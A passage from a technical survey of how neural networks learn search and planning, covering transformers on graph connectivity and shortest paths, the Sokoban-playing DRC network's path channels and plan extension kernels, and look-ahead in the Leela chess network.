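The network often merged less than it could have. Each vertex in the middle of the chain appears twice in the prompt, once for each of its edges, and the two tokens can hold different sets. Suppose that after one merge, the set at one token for vertex 2 reaches vertex 4, while the set at the other reaches only vertex 3. If vertex 0 copies from the second token, its set grows by one edge instead of two. The paper calls a merge "maximal" if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the network trained on balanced graphs, 69% to 86% of merges were maximal, and the share was highest at long look-aheads.

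Training put no pressure on the network to do better, because six perfect doublings cover 64 edges and the longest look-ahead that fits in the prompt is 20.

This also explains the last row of the accuracy table. A network that always doubled would need four doublings to cover 12 edges, and those four would also cover 16. The network trained on look-aheads up to 12 scored 0.99 at 13, 0.96 at 14, 0.84 at 15 and 0.67 at 16, and was at chance from 17 on. It had learned a method that worked only slightly beyond the distances in training. The procedure the paper describes has no limit at 14, so the limit comes from the learned weights.

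*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) reports that looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, also do only as much per loop as they need to. Every network that learned to multiply out a long sequence of elements solved a constant number of further positions per loop, which matched the minimum needed to finish within the loops that training allowed. The pace can also differ within one network. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow a path for eight steps, and in one of the networks some runs advanced mainly one vertex per loop and others mainly two.

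### Larger graphs and larger networks

The title of the 2024 paper comes from its experiments on scale. One experiment kept the network at eight layers and raised the maximum graph size to 50 vertices, with 14 training runs for each size. The share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Depth can't have been the obstacle, because eight doublings, one per layer, cover 256 edges. Another experiment used graphs of up to 31 vertices and networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million weights. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner but needed no fewer examples to get from there to a solution.

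Writing out intermediate steps helped only partly. When the network had to continue a depth-first search one vertex at a time, three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but training still got harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned this task from fewer examples but needed more total computation.

The paper suggests on this basis that future transformers will not learn to search by standard training. The evidence is limited for such a broad claim, because it comes from 2024 networks that were each trained from scratch on a single task and had at most 60 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has. The team says that much larger networks, training that moves from easy to hard graphs, and looped transformers might change the outcome.

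*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that a failure to learn can come from the form of the training examples. It studied star-shaped graphs where the network has to write out the whole arm that ends at the goal. Transformers that attend only to earlier tokens chose the right arm no more often than chance, even with nine vertices in the graph. Only the first vertex of the arm requires a search, because each later one can be found by looking up an edge from the vertex before it. The networks learned only the lookup. Hiding or replacing some of the preceding vertices during training made the task learnable, though it still got harder as the graphs grew. The shortcut can't explain the 2024 result, because the network there outputs only one vertex.

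Architecture and training settings matter too. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to follow a ring of 16 vertices for up to 15 steps. A block of four layers applied eight times learned the task in all five runs. An ordinary 32-layer network, with eight times as many weights, failed in all five, but succeeded in four of five when the team lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Neither network did well on a ring of 32 vertices. The looped network managed six steps in one run out of three, and the ordinary one never got beyond the first step.

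### Tripling the distance

An attention layer can do better than double the distance if the edges run both ways. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, the attention weight between two vertices is positive when their sets overlap. On a two-way chain where each vertex holds itself and its neighbours, vertex 0 holds 0–1 and vertex 2 holds 1–3. Both contain 1, so vertex 0 attends to vertex 2, copies its set and now reaches 3. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer computes

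H Hᵀ H

where H is the table of sets and Hᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Three copies of H give three times the distance, which is where the limit of 3^L for L layers comes from. Two layers reach nine edges, enough for the chain of eight. With one-way edges the overlap proves nothing, since two vertices can both lead to 1 without either leading to the other.

The limit of 3^L edges is exact for L-layer networks whose attention weights have no negative parameters. Ye and colleagues proved that every such network gets some graph of diameter 3^L + 1 wrong. The networks they trained showed the same limit, although training allowed negative values. Accuracy was at least 99% on pairs of vertices up to nine edges apart with two layers and up to 27 apart with three, but the networks were unreliable beyond those distances.

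Their explanation of the heuristic depends on this limit. Under a symmetry that they also observed in trained networks, each layer's weights split into two parts. A local part combines information only between vertices with neighbours in common, which amounts to taking powers of the adjacency matrix. A global part counts each vertex's edges, regardless of where they go, and gives two vertices a high score for being connected if both have many edges. If two connected vertices in a training graph are further apart than 3^L, the local part can't give the pair a positive score, whatever its weights. The global part can, so training strengthens it. Training on graphs made of separate pieces weakens the global part, because there it predicts connections that don't exist.

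A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 vertices learned a heuristic that testing on similar graphs did not reveal. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it almost never got every pair of vertices right on a graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains, where connected vertices are at most nine steps apart. The same network handled the two chains when it was trained only on graphs within its capacity.

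Training on graphs that are too easy also causes problems. Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer network that could handle distances of up to three edges, but only on graphs in which connected vertices were at most two edges apart. It handled chains of two edges but failed on longer ones. The naive graphs in the 2024 paper caused a similar failure because they contained almost no problems that needed five steps. A training set has to include distances close to the network's limit but few beyond it.

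If one block of layers repeats, the rule it has learned can go further than training took it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained such a block for three loops on graphs made up of eight separate paths of four vertices. Run for six loops, it was right about every pair in a graph made of two paths of 16 vertices. Fewer loops missed connections and more loops invented them. For their simplified network, the state after t loops is

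Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

P is a matrix that spreads information from each vertex to its neighbours, and each loop cubes it. E is a matrix whose entries are all equal, so it treats every pair of vertices alike, and γ is a learned number. If γ is slightly below 1, the part that depends on the graph fades with each loop. At γ = 0.999, that part keeps about 99% of its strength after three loops and 70% after six, but only 4% after eight. Training pushes γ below 1 because three loops don't quite finish spreading information across the training graphs, and shrinking the unfinished part lowers the error.

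### Depth-first search, written out

All of these networks search inside the forward pass, without writing down their steps. A transformer that does write them down can run a textbook method in two layers, as *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* showed in November 2026. The paper gives the weights for a depth-first search on any directed graph, including graphs with loops, and computer-checked proofs that it works.

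The first layer copies each token's predecessor, so every edge token holds both ends of its edge and every written step holds the step before it. The second layer has two heads. The forward head finds the edges that leave the current vertex and adds c₁ to the score of the vertex at the end of each, then subtracts c₁ from the score of every vertex already in the written trace. The backtracking head attends to the written moves into and out of the current vertex. Each move to a child cancels with the move back, which leaves only the move that first reached the current vertex. The vertex that move came from gets a smaller score, c₂.

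On the graph from A to H, suppose the network has written A, B, D. No edge leaves D, so the forward head adds nothing, and the backtracking head gives c₂ to B, the vertex before D. The network writes B. Edges lead from B to D and E. D is already in the trace, so its score is zero, while E keeps its c₁. The backtracking head skips the finished trip to D and gives c₂ to A. Since c₁ is larger than c₂, the network writes E next. The network can always backtrack, but it does so only when no edge from the current vertex leads to a new one.

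To do this, any one-layer transformer must have a size (heads times width times numerical precision) that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of vertices. With two layers, the size grows only slightly faster than the number of vertices.

The paper also proved that idealized gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, finds the second layer's rule. The proof covers only the case where the first layer is fixed, the starting weights have a special form, and the training graphs are all copies of one small skeleton with the vertices relabelled. In an experiment, the learned rule nevertheless came to choose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations, drawn from 300 random graphs of 16 vertices. The last situations it got right were at vertices with an edge back to the vertex the search had just come from, because there both heads add to the score for going back.

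Path-merging returns in deeper networks. For any k of at least 3, the paper constructs a k-layer transformer that checks before each move whether one of the unvisited neighbours leads to the goal within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. This is nine steps with six layers and 33 with eight. Each additional layer roughly doubles the distance by combining reachable sets, as in the chain above. If no neighbour passes the test, the network makes an ordinary depth-first move. The moves the network writes out therefore form a textbook search, with path-merging inside each step. The paper constructs these deeper networks rather than training them, and the proof that gradient descent finds the rule covers only two layers. The test also doesn't guarantee a shortest path, since it accepts any neighbour close enough to the goal.

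### Steering by distance in a learned space

Path-merging keeps a record of which vertices are reachable, whereas the shortest-path network of Cohen and colleagues has only the positions that its first layer assigns to the edges. The team derived a program from this network, Spectral Line Navigation, that specifies the method precisely.

The program begins with the line graph, in which linked points stand for edges that share a vertex. From this it forms the normalized Laplacian, a matrix with a 1 in each diagonal entry, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where points i and j have a link, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of links at point i. Its eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues vary slowly from one point to the next, so using them as coordinates puts neighbouring edges close together. At each step the program then picks

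the edge e at the current vertex that minimizes ‖xₑ − x_f‖ over all edges f at the target

where xₑ is the position of edge e, and it moves to the other end of e.

In a ring of five vertices, a start S and a target T are joined by S–U–T, which has two edges, and S–V–W–T, which has three. The line graph is also a ring of five, and its first two eigenvectors place the five edges at the corners of a regular pentagon. From S the program can take S–U or S–V, and the edges at T are U–T and W–T. S–U and U–T are next to each other on the pentagon, 0.74 apart, while the other pairings of an edge at S with an edge at T are diagonals, 1.20 apart. The program therefore goes to U. There, the edge U–T is itself one of the target's edges, at distance zero, so the program completes the path without having compared the lengths of the two routes.

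Only the computation of the positions uses the whole graph. In the network, this computation also happens before the goal can affect it, because the edges come first in the prompt and a token cannot attend to later ones. The register tokens on trees have the same limitation, but they store pieces of actual paths, whereas here a path exists only once the network has written it.

In the network with four attention heads, distances between edges in the first layer had a correlation of 0.92 with distances between the program's coordinates. The paper doesn't show how a single layer computes such coordinates, and it reports no experiment that changes an edge's position to see whether the path changes too.

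The team tested one prediction of this account. The Laplacian of the line graph has a row for every edge, and a graph of ten vertices has up to 45 edges, so a network that stores fewer than 45 numbers per token shouldn't have room for it. A network with 64 numbers per token learned the task, and one with 32 did not. The smaller network did learn it when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. These results fit the account, but a network that stored facts about every edge in some other way might well hit the same limit.

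The program's score of 99.32% also seems to allow a different number of coordinates for each graph, because the paper counts how many the program needed to find the shortest path in each one. One coordinate was enough for roughly 80% of the graphs, and the others needed more. A program with the number fixed in advance might do worse, and the paper doesn't explain how the network would choose it. The network's own mistakes do look like those of a method that judges by approximate distance, since they were most common where many other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest one.

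## Building a plan from both ends in a Sokoban network

The transformers in the previous sections answered questions about a graph they were given. A network that plays a game has to work out the possible moves from the board and keep to a plan as the board changes. Researchers can now follow the plans of one such network, which plays Sokoban, from the first fragments to the moves they produce.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The training levels are ten-by-ten grids with a wall around the edge, and each has four boxes and four targets. The network earns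 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

### A network with no planner built in

Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed this type of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that moves followed by high rewards become more likely. The training was model-free, meaning that the network was given no simulator of the game and no search program to run on one.

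The network's hidden state is a stack of grids called channels, each the same shape as the board, so every square has its own numbers. To update a channel, the network combines the numbers in the three-by-three patch around each square, using a small grid of weights, called a kernel, that is the same for every square. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers with 32 channels each and about 1.29 million weights. All three layers run three times per move, and each of these runs is called a "tick", so the network performs nine rounds of updates per move. It carries its hidden state over to the next move.

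Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with networks that had a planning method built in, including the Value Iteration Network, whose layers imitate the sweeps of value iteration. On large mazes, where value iteration fits the task well, the DRC solved 99% and the Value Iteration Network solved 97%. On Sokoban, the scores were 99% and 56%. The result shows that copying a textbook method into a network's structure can be worse than leaving training to find a method, though it doesn't show that the DRC plans.

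### Signs of a plan

A network that plans should do better with extra computation before it acts. Guez and colleagues tested this by making the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it extra ticks on an unchanged board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped hidden state did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 network, which walks in circles to gain time, is a DRC(3,3) trained along the same lines. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles it walked early in a level. The team also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These versions spent about the same total time circling and standing still, but more of it standing still. Only a few of the circles therefore seem to be accidents.

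More computing time could help for reasons other than planning, so researchers looked for the plan itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed it for the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes worked well, although each could read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate over 15 extra ticks of computation.

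Bush and colleagues then edited the plans in levels with a short route and a long one. They added numbers to the hidden state that, according to the probes, meant "never" along the short route and the desired direction at the start of the long one. Edits to the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of cases and a box take it in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

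Another test used a corridor with one target at its entrance, and a box and a second target at its far end. The player starts next to another box that it can push straight onto the entrance target, but doing so blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With a corridor of two squares, the network solved at least half of the levels without any extra thinking. With 14 squares, it needed three thinking steps to reach that rate. During those steps, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end, and once it reached the entrance, the plan for the box next to the player changed. If the network were applying a rule of thumb about corridors, it wouldn't need more time for longer ones.

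Bush and colleagues described the process as a parallelized form of bidirectional search, since several routes grew at once from both boxes and targets. They inferred this from changes in the plans they decoded with a probe, which can't show which weights cause those changes. Taufeeque and colleagues had been more cautious in 2024. They found a plan in the hidden state but no sign of a score for comparing plans. The benefit of thinking time also didn't track the number of states A* expanded on the same levels. A* is a textbook search that expands the states with the lowest estimated total cost first. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the best.

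### Path channels

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues went back to the 2024 network and examined its weights. They published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that they could read the plan without a probe. In a "box-down" channel, a high activation at a square means that a box on that square will move down. Other channels do the same for the other three directions and for the player's own movements. A few use negative activations instead, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. They counted 20 channels for box movements, 10 for the player's movements and 29 that mix several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next move, and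 21 have no clear meaning.

A route is then a chain of squares, each holding the direction to the next one, and the network has no separate list of moves. This lets a fixed number of channels store a route of any length, but the stored directions conflict when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term channels, for roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels, for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box has to move right from a square and a later box has to move down from it. The long-term channel holds "down" while the short-term channel holds "right" and suppresses the short-term version of "down". When the first box has gone, the suppression ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

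Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network depends on information stored in these channels. They replaced the activations of selected channels with those the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from an empty hidden state. This keeps what the network can compute in one step and removes anything built up over several.

| Channels with wiped memory | Fall in the solve rate |
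|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels wiped, because wiping 59 should do more damage than wiping 37. When equal numbers were wiped, the path channels still mattered about four times as much. The other channels also hold something useful, since wiping their memory reduced the number of solved levels by a tenth.

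The team also edited single channels to make the network choose a different move. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the 2024 probes, a small gap given margins of two or three points on each. Edits to the player's channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probes. A probe can give weight to any channel that varies with the plan, including channels that don't affect the move, and editing those channels does nothing to change it. Edits to the player's channels succeeded less often than edits to the box channels because the player's channels affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations.

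### Growing the plan

A plan begins with the encoder, which reads the board. Its kernels put segments of activation into the path channels near boxes, targets and the player. Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen these segments.

Take the box-down channel and write D(r, c) for its activation in row r and column c, with rows numbered from the top. R and L are the channels for right and left. In a simplified form, which omits each square's memory of its earlier value, the update is

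new D(r, c) = a × [D(r−1, c) + D(r+1, c)] + b × [R(r, c−1) + L(r, c+1) + R(r+1, c) + L(r+1, c)] + encoder(r, c)

The term D(r−1, c) extends a route forwards. If a box goes down from the square above, it arrives here and can continue down. D(r+1, c) extends a route backwards. If the plan sends a box down from the square below, the box must first reach that square, and a push down from here would move it there. The four terms with weight b do the same for routes that turn a corner. The encoder's term is positive where a segment should begin and negative where there is an obstacle.

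In the trained network, the weights for going straight are much larger than those for turning. A segment therefore tends to run in a straight line until signals that mark targets or obstacles stop it.

These kernels contain part of the rules of the game. They put activation on the square where a push would leave the box, which a textbook search would compute with its transition rule. No programmer supplied this rule, and the reward did not specify it.

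Suppose a box stands in row 1, column 1, and its target is in row 4, column 4. A block of wall fills the four squares between them, and the player has enough room to get behind the box at each corner. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes take six pushes. If every segment grows by one square at a time, they develop like this, with each square written as (row, column):

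| Extensions | Down from the box | Right into the target | Right from the box | Down into the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | (4,3) | (1,1) | (3,4) |
| 1 | (1,1) to (2,1) | (4,2) to (4,3) | (1,1) to (1,2) | (2,4) to (3,4) |
| 2 | (1,1) to (3,1) | (4,1) to (4,3) | (1,1) to (1,3) | (1,4) to (3,4) |

After two extensions, the last push down from (3,1) leaves the box on (4,1), where the segment leading right into the target begins. The other route has joined at (1,4) in the same way. A route growing only from the box would have needed five extensions.

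### The contest between two routes

One example in the paper is a level of this kind, with one box, one target and two equally good routes. On the first move, both routes are already partly visible in the box-down and box-right channels, because the encoder kernel covers a wider patch of the board than the other kernels. The extension kernels fill in the gaps over the next few ticks. The box's square then has similar activations for "down" and "right", although the box can move in only one direction.

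A winner-takes-all mechanism settles this. At each square, the short-term channel for a direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. A simple rule with invented numbers shows how this turns a small lead into a clear decision. Each tick, multiply a direction's activation by 1.5, subtract half of its rival's, and keep the result between 0 and 1:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
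| Down | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Right | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |

The gap doubles every tick. An exact tie would last forever under this rule, but the trained network's box-down channels strengthen themselves more than its box-right channels do, so the network settles on "down". In the paper's example, the choice at the box's square was settled by the end of the second move's computation. The extension kernels then spread the result along both routes, which stabilizes the chosen route and removes the other.

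Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by setting the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. The network then kept both routes active instead of settling on one. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so plans for later boxes can persist through it.

This amounts to a comparison between candidates, made square by square between the same activations that store the plan. The 2024 study had looked for a comparison between candidates and not found one, but it searched for a separate number giving the value of each whole plan.

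### Pruning a route that hits a wall

The extension kernels also spread the negative activation that obstacles produce. In the update above, a negative value lowers its neighbours just as a positive one raises them. The forward kernels spread negative activation from the start of a route towards the end, and the backward kernels spread it the other way, so a blocked route loses its activation square by square.

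In one level of 20 by 20 squares, a chain of planned moves grew backwards from the target until it reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. It went straight on because the network's weights favoured straight lines. It met a wall, turned, and then ran into another wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back along the chain and weakened the straight branch at the junction. The other branch, which had been weaker until then, then grew until it met the chain coming from the box, and the network solved the level.

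When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the chain went through the wall and the network never found the right route. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a plan's activation fell by more than half in one step next to a negative square. Flipping the sign of that square prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure weakly supports the pruning account in short-term channels. The researchers attribute this to other sources of negative activation in those channels, the winner-takes-all contest and rules that avoid hopeless positions, which the test did not filter out.

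Pruning of this kind matches a named algorithm in a simpler setting. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short post about earlier work at FAR.AI, the research institute behind the Sokoban analysis, describes a recurrent network that learned to mark the path through a maze. Positive numbers spread from the two ends of the path and negative numbers spread from every dead end until they met. The post's author later found the same method on Wikipedia under the name "dead-end filling". The evidence came from watching the output change, with no tests on the weights. The mazes were also trees, so only one route could survive, whereas in Sokoban several can and the network has to choose between them.

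### From the plan to the next move

The box channels hold the main plan, and the player channels follow it. The player channels' kernels copy each planned push to the square behind the box, where the player has to stand, and separate extension kernels connect the player to the box. Four channels, one per direction, then pick out the planned move at the player's current square. Four more spread that move across the whole grid, and the final part of the network reads it. Edits to these last two groups changed the move in about 99% of cases.

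After the player moves, the encoder receives the new positions and puts activation of the opposite sign on the squares where the player and the box now stand. This deletes the completed moves, so the plan gets shorter from its start as the player carries it out, without a counter to track the player's progress.

### The route that connects first

In ordinary levels, the network usually picks the shorter of two routes. This could mean the activations measure the total penalty for a route, as the numbers in value iteration do. The network loses 0.1 points for each step in training, so a value table based on the reward would give lower numbers to longer routes.

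The researchers tested this on a level with one route of 7 squares and one of 13. They set the network's starting hidden state by hand to contain most of both routes, with two squares missing from each. The network filled the gaps in both and chose the longer one. The researchers attribute this choice to the straight-line kernels, which gave the longer route a stronger activation when it reached the target. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

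The network takes whichever route connects first, or the one with stronger activations if both connect at the same time. Kernels extend a plan by about one square at a time, so a short route normally connects before a long one, and competition between them then eliminates the long one. The network favors short routes only because its plans grow this way. The six extra pushes on the longer route would lower the score by 0.6 points, but nothing in the path channels reflects this.

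Taufeeque and colleagues found that activation in these channels fades as a plan grows very long, so their claim that the channels don't capture plan length at all is a little too strong. But the fading doesn't correspond to the step cost, and on large boards it works against long routes even when there is no shorter one. The network also has an output that estimates future reward, which training uses to judge its moves. The team thinks this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network computes something about the length of its plan without using it to choose between routes.

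In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say the network has "sort of a value function" and call it a mesa-optimizer. The paper describes the mismatch between the path channels and the reward as benign. In the levels the network was trained on, a route that connects sooner is nearly always shorter, so training put little pressure on the network to correct the mismatch.

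### Larger boards and other networks

The network applies the same kernels at every square, so they can run on a board of any size, but the final part of the network only works on boards of 10 by 10 squares. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a small probe that reads the next move from the hidden state. The network could then solve some much larger levels, but not all. In a zigzag level made of one long corridor, it succeeded on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, however long it ran.

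According to the 2025 analysis, the activation faded after 10 to 15 squares on a 40 by 40 board because training on small boards had made the kernels strong enough only for short distances. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the plan reached further, and the network solved a 40 by 40 version of the junction level and zigzags of up to 25 by 25. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop, pruning stopped working, and activations elsewhere changed erratically. The improvement from strengthening the kernels is good evidence that their weakness caused the original failure. The narrow range of workable factors also shows how much the procedure depends on a balance between growth and decay.

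The same parts appear in networks trained from other random starting weights. The team trained four more networks and labelled their channels automatically, because labelling by hand takes too long. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels that work in both directions, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. It scored only 73.7 out of 100 at recovering the hand-made box and player labels. In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

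All five networks share one architecture, and its grid-shaped hidden state favours plans that spread from square to square. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a network of another type, but did not reverse-engineer its weights. The account of DRC(3,3) is also incomplete. It doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player's starting position by one square sometimes changes the route it chooses. The tidy kernels are averages, and most of the individual box-down kernels shown in the paper don't have the expected pattern. The simple update above therefore describes the channels' combined effect better than that of any single channel.

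### Compared with the textbook methods

The DRC has counterparts to most parts of a bidirectional search but divides the work differently. Value iteration is closer in some ways, because it also updates all states at once, each using only its neighbours.

| | Bidirectional search | Value iteration | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The position of the player and all boxes | The same | One square and one direction, for each box separately |
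| What grows | Two frontiers, one state at a time | Values, backwards from the goal | Segments of route, forwards and backwards, everywhere at once |
| Record of work | Frontiers and a list of visited states | A table of values | Graded activations in the path channels |
| Blocked routes | The program stops expanding them | They keep a low value | Negative activation spreads back and erases them |
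| Choice | A path on which the frontiers meet | The move with the highest value | The strongest direction at a square, usually on the route that connected first |

The first row accounts for much of the difference. An open eight-by-eight room with four boxes and a player has about 38 million possible arrangements, and the textbook methods treat each one as a separate state. On a ten-by-ten board, all the network's channels together, including the path channels, hold 9,600 numbers. The network needs so few because it plans a route for each box as if the boxes were mostly independent, and resolves conflicts afterwards. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target. Only one box had an alternative, and a tick or two later the plan sent it elsewhere. A textbook search would never have represented this conflict, because no legal state has two boxes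 on one square.

The network is fast because it has no frontier, so a single tick can lengthen every unfinished route on the board. But the network also has no visited list to stop its plan from going round in circles. Only the balance of its weights prevents loops, and the plan did loop when the kernels were too strong.

In the DRC, a path segment can be partly planned, and its strength can rise or fall as evidence arrives from both ends, whereas in a textbook search a path is either on the frontier or not. The same activations therefore hold the plan and rate it, which a program would do separately. Extending and pruning a route are also the same operation, since the kernels add up the contents of neighbouring squares and the sign determines whether the route is extended or pruned.

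Like the DRC, value iteration stores numbers that spread from square to square, and the DRC's path channels resemble a table that rates each move on each square. But at every update, value iteration takes the value of the best available move and subtracts a penalty for each step. The DRC adds contributions together and ignores the step penalty, and competition between directions determines the choice of move. The DRC also spreads plans forwards from the boxes, which value iteration doesn't do.

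The textbook methods have guarantees that the network lacks. A breadth-first search proves that a level has no solution when it runs out of states to expand. When the DRC pushes a box into a position that makes the level unsolvable, it walks in circles until the time limit.

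## Look-ahead without a known procedure in chess and language models

The Sokoban network is small enough for researchers to trace its plans to particular kernels. Chess networks and language models are much larger. Researchers can show that some of them look ahead, meaning they use information about a later move or word to choose the current one, but mostly can't say how the networks arrive at that information.

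A chess player can look ahead without searching. Suppose the player follows one tempting sacrifice for three moves and plays it if it ends in checkmate. If it doesn't, the player makes a solid-looking move without working out where that leads. A search would compare at least two lines of play, but this player follows only one. So finding that a network represents a future move isn't enough to show that it searches.

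### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a textbook method that mostly explores the moves that look best so far. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives every legal move a probability in one forward pass. Without the search, it still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so the team guessed that the network also stores each future move at the squares involved in that move.

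"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a smaller version of it does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead here, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

To test this, the team made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so a drop of 1.88 would take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the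 most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information to the square where the network uses it. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

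Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece, and they appear to work out what a future move would lead to. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the team stopped the rook heads from drawing on its landing square. Blocking heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

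These results are strong evidence that Leela uses future moves in these puzzles. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, because the team picked puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues say they don't know the exact algorithm and didn't test whether Leela compares different lines.

### Two lines in one forward pass

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from later moves. It responded most when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to and the player's next move went elsewhere, whether this happened at moves one to three or further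 on, which suggests a reusable rule. But unlike a textbook search, which would apply one rule to every position, the network relied heavily on the fifth move in some types of puzzle and hardly at all in others, and some heads played a larger part when checkmate was near.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. Both lines therefore influence the choice in the same forward pass.

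This is closer to search, although the lines may not interact until the end. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others. The network could score each move separately and compare the scores only when it turns them into probabilities. The head in layer 12 passed information along each line separately, which is consistent with this. The network would still be choosing between scored candidates, but without expanding a tree of possibilities. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

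A later Leela network also seems to score candidate moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's layers down into features, units that each respond to something recognizable, such as an enemy knight or the squares a bishop can reach. They then traced which features affect the probability of each candidate move. The pathways for different candidates ran largely in parallel, and in the later layers each converged on the squares of its own move.

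In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on defence. A tree search one move deep would have found the checkmate.

### Solutions that disappear

Leela often finds the right move in its middle layers and then plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given one and recorded the move the network then chose. It played at 1,082 Elo with only the layers up to layer 10 active and at 2,268 with every layer active.

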